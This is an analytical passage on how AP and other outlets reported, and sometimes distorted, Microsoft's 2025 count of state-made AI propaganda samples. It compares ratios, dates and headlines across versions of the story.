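Microsoft (2026) gives little prominence to influence operations or to any count of AI samples. Its contents list has no heading for influence operations, though it includes a section on "Nation-state and geopolitical threats". On the edition's web page, Microsoft warns in its top ten takeaways that AI-generated content "erodes confidence in digital communications". Neither the takeaways nor the page's key figures include a count of AI samples.

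Microsoft's emphasis had moved to AI in hacking. Microsoft (2026), an employee's summary of the edition, begins with how quickly attackers now exploit software flaws. It also says that AI-orchestrated attacks are becoming more autonomous but that their volume remains low. Microsoft did not similarly indicate the level of AI-generated propaganda when it published the 2025 chart.

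## How the press reported the figures

Microsoft published the 2025 edition on 16 October 2025. AP ran a story by David Klepper the same day, and news sites from the United States to the Philippines reprinted it. In the second paragraph, AP reported that Microsoft had found "more than 200 instances" in July 2025 of hostile states making fake online content with AI. By AP's account, that was over twice the July 2024 figure and over ten times "the number seen in 2023".

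### Where the number came from

AP credits these figures to Microsoft's report and does not mention a chart, an interview or a briefing. But the report shows only a curve and does not state the figures. Klepper must have read them off the curve or got them from someone who had them, most likely Microsoft.

AP could plausibly have read "more than 200" off the chart or got the figure from Microsoft. The chart's vertical axis has a mark every 50 samples, so "more than 200" is about as precise as a reader could be. AP also quotes Amy Hogan-Burney, the Microsoft vice president who oversaw the report, calling this "a pivotal moment". The quotation isn't in Microsoft's launch post, so Klepper may well have spoken to her, and Microsoft could have supplied the figure then.

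AP's figure of more than 200 samples in July alone would settle whether the chart shows monthly counts or a running total if Microsoft gave AP that figure. If Klepper read it off the curve, it is just one interpretation of the chart.

AP also changed Microsoft's "samples" to "instances" of states using AI. One instance could be a whole operation that produced dozens of samples. The chart also counts samples by the date they were posted, so it cannot show how many Microsoft identified in July.

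### Double or four times

Three days later, *The Epoch Times*, an American newspaper strongly critical of the Chinese government, published an article by Lily Zhou. Zhou also reported more than 200 instances for July 2025, but described this as more than four times the number in July 2024 and more than ten times that in July 2023.

AP and Zhou can both be right about how much the curve rose from July 2024 to July 2025, because anything that has more than quadrupled has also more than doubled.

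AP's and Zhou's versions leave quite different impressions, though. If each ratio is roughly exact and the July 2025 figure is 200, AP's version gives about 20, 100 and 200 for July 2023, 2024 and 2025, which is fivefold growth in the first year and twofold in the second. Zhou's gives about 20, 50 and 200, which is growth of two and a half times and then fourfold. AP's readers would think that growth was slowing, and Zhou's that it was speeding up. Microsoft's remark that AI use had "picked up aggressively" in the previous six months fits Zhou's version better.

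Zhou's comparison, if correct, is also more informative than AP's, because it rules out a figure of 100 for July 2024 and AP's does not. Zhou compares July with July both times, whereas AP's "number seen in 2023" could mean July or the whole year.

### What happened in the rewrites

AP's sentence contains a count, two ratios and three dates, and other outlets soon got parts of it wrong. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, shortened the story. NDTV's *Microsoft Warns Russia, China And Iran Using AI As Cyber Weapon* kept the text but added a subheading. MarketBeat, an American stock market site, put a list of "key points" above AP's text.

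| Version | The count | Compared with 2024 | Compared with 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP | More than 200 in July 2025 | More than double July 2024 | More than ten times "the number seen in 2023" |
| *The Epoch Times* | More than 200 in July 2025 | More than four times July 2024 | More than ten times July 2023 |
| UNB | Over 200 in July 2025 | More than double "the cases recorded in 2024" | Ten times higher than in 2023 |
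| NDTV, subheading | More than 200 in July 2025 | Double last year's figure | No comparison |
| MarketBeat, key points | Over 200 in July 2024 | No comparison | A "significant rise from previous years" |

UNB's small change greatly inflates the increase. A month with more than double the cases of an entire year would have more than 24 times that year's monthly average, whereas AP had reported only a doubling. The error wasn't in everything UNB sent out, since a Bangladeshi newspaper, *The Financial Express*, ran AP's wording under a UNB credit with "July 2024" intact.

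MarketBeat dated the finding a year too early, but gave the correct date two paragraphs later. NDTV's subheading is vaguer than AP's sentence, but it adds that the count is for July "alone". CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure, also added the word. "Alone" means that the figure cannot be a running total, but Microsoft's chart does not establish that.

AP wrote, in its own voice, that AI can turn badly worded phishing emails into fluent English and generate digital clones of senior officials. UNB also put a reworded version of that sentence in quotation marks and attributed it to Microsoft's report.

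### "Cyberattacks on the US"

AP's story was headlined "Russia, China increasingly using AI to escalate cyberattacks on the US". The count of 200 does not support the headline. It covers influence content such as fake videos, which are not cyberattacks in the usual sense of breaking into or disabling a computer system. The chart also doesn't break the count down by target, so a video for Taiwanese voters would count the same as one for Americans.

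Other parts of the report give the headline some support. In their introduction, Hogan-Burney and Igor Tsyganskiy, Microsoft's chief information security officer, write that states "continue to accelerate AI use" in cyber and influence operations. Microsoft also lists ways adversaries already use AI, including phishing and searching for software flaws. But these adversaries include criminals, and Microsoft gives no figure for how many attacks by states involved AI.

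State hackers from different countries target the United States to different degrees. In Microsoft's data, which comes from its warnings to customers, the United States accounts for 50% of North Korean targeting, 20% of Russian and 6% of Iranian. Israel accounts for 64% of Iranian targeting. The Russian figure needs a caveat, because Microsoft tracks Ukraine separately and considers it Russia's main target. These percentages cover all kinds of hacking, with or without AI.

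AP's opening sentence also lists North Korea among the states that have sharply increased their use of AI, but Microsoft's chart of sophistication and impact scores covers only China, Iran and Russia. AP's example for North Korea is a scheme in which its workers use AI personas to pose as Americans and get remote technology jobs. The scheme uses AI to deceive, but its aim is to collect salaries and steal secrets, not to change opinions. The scheme is also the main reason the United States ranks so high among North Korea's targets.

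AP also seems to have mixed up two rankings. It reported that criminals and foreign adversaries targeted the United States most, followed by Israel and Ukraine. In Microsoft's table of the countries where cyber threats most often affected customers in the first half of 2025, the United States is first with 24.8%, Britain second with 5.6%, Israel third and Ukraine fifth. AP's order matches the one Zhou gives for operations by states, where the United States had 623 in the year to June, followed by Israel and Ukraine. AP probably applied the ranking for states to all attackers. Its explanation, that the wars involving Israel and Ukraine had spread online, makes much more sense for states than for criminals.

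Klepper's text is more careful than the headline, which an editor may have written. It describes the 200 instances as "fake content online", not as attacks, and notes that criminal gangs carry out most of the world's cyberattacks. Readers who finished the article would have a fairly good idea of the overall threat, but those who saw only the headline and the number would probably think Microsoft had counted 200 AI-powered attacks on America in a month.

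### Microsoft's own emphasis

The title and first paragraph of Microsoft's launch post are about extortion and ransomware. Microsoft says at least 52% of attacks with known motives were for financial gain and only 4% were purely for espionage. The post has two sentences on AI in state influence operations and gives no count of AI samples.

AP was free to choose its subject, and the 52% and 4% figures describe attacks on computer systems, so they don't show that propaganda is rare or unimportant. But AP gave its second paragraph to a figure that Microsoft had not stated in the text of either the report's page on influence operations or the launch post, and few readers could have known how little Microsoft had explained it.

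Some of the specialist press followed the order of topics in Microsoft's report more closely. Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* starts with stolen passwords and ransomware, and mentions synthetic media in influence campaigns in a single sentence, without the count. The article is less memorable than AP's version, but it contains nothing misleading about AI propaganda.

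### Denials and outside comment

AP noted that Russia, China and Iran have denied using cyber operations for espionage, disruption and disinformation. China accuses the United States of trying to "smear" it while carrying out its own cyberattacks.

In a statement sent to AP on the day of publication, Iran's mission to the United Nations said that Iran "does not initiate" offensive cyber operations against any state but, as a victim of them, would respond in proportion. A government that considers itself under attack can call almost any operation a response, so this rules out little. The statement, as AP quoted it, does not mention AI-generated content. NDTV's version of the story omits the statement, so its readers got only the general denial.

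The only outside expert in the AP story is Nicole Jiang, chief executive of Fable, a San Francisco security company that uses AI to detect fake employees. She called security "a cat-and-mouse game" and said that AI was a critical defence as well as a tool for hackers. Her comments are relevant to the North Korean workers, though her company sells a product against that threat. AP quoted nobody independent on whether the count of AI samples was sound or what it meant. A researcher who studies propaganda might have asked whether 200 was a monthly figure and how many people had seen the content.

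### Coverage of the earlier editions

Reporters and Microsoft had both paid less attention to AI propaganda in 2023. Computer Weekly led with state hackers' shift from destructive attacks towards espionage and influence operations, and noted AI's growing role. SecurityWeek reported that Russia and China were widening their influence operations. In *Cyberattacks hit 120 countries driven by espionage*, the Angolan technology site Menos Fios presented AI as a weapon for perfecting phishing messages.

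The 2024 edition is a better test because its finding of "limited effect" made AI propaganda look less alarming. Much of the coverage left that finding out. ABC News' *Cyber criminals are increasingly helping Russia and China target the US*, an AP story about criminal gangs working for governments, describes fake websites and social media accounts aimed at American voters but never mentions AI.

Other outlets covered AI but omitted Microsoft's statement that it had not seen AI-generated content sway audiences. Campus Technology's *Reports Note Increasing Threat of Nation-State-Sponsored Cyber Attacks* reproduced Microsoft's table of how much each state used AI, but left out that statement, which appears directly above the table in Microsoft's launch post. NTD's *Russia, China Enlist Cyber Gangs to Target US and Allies* (2024) described the fake recording of Terry Gou and Russian and Iranian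 sites full of AI-generated content, also without the statement. Neowin's headline, *Microsoft warns of 600M daily cyberattacks with rising AI sophistication*, sounds more alarming than Microsoft's own heading, which described attackers as "experimenting" with generative AI.

The Australian site GovTechReview did publish the finding, but only because it ran Microsoft's post almost in full, under the title *Escalating cyberthreats demand stronger global defence and cooperation* (Burt, 2024).

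Some coverage reported this sort of finding clearly when MTAC published separate reports on the 2024 elections. The Edge Malaysia reported few signs that sophisticated deepfake videos had swayed people broadly. The Decoder quoted MTAC's observation that many actors had gone back to simple manipulations and false claims under trusted logos. MTAC's reports were about influence operations, so it was natural for journalists to cover their findings on AI. The launch post for the annual edition made the same point in one sentence near the end, after covering ransomware, scams and criminal gangs.

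These two AP stories still gave a lopsided picture of the annual reports. Someone who relied on them alone would have read nothing about AI propaganda in 2024, then read in 2025 that it had more than doubled in a year. They would not have learned that Microsoft had looked for an effect on audiences and not found one.
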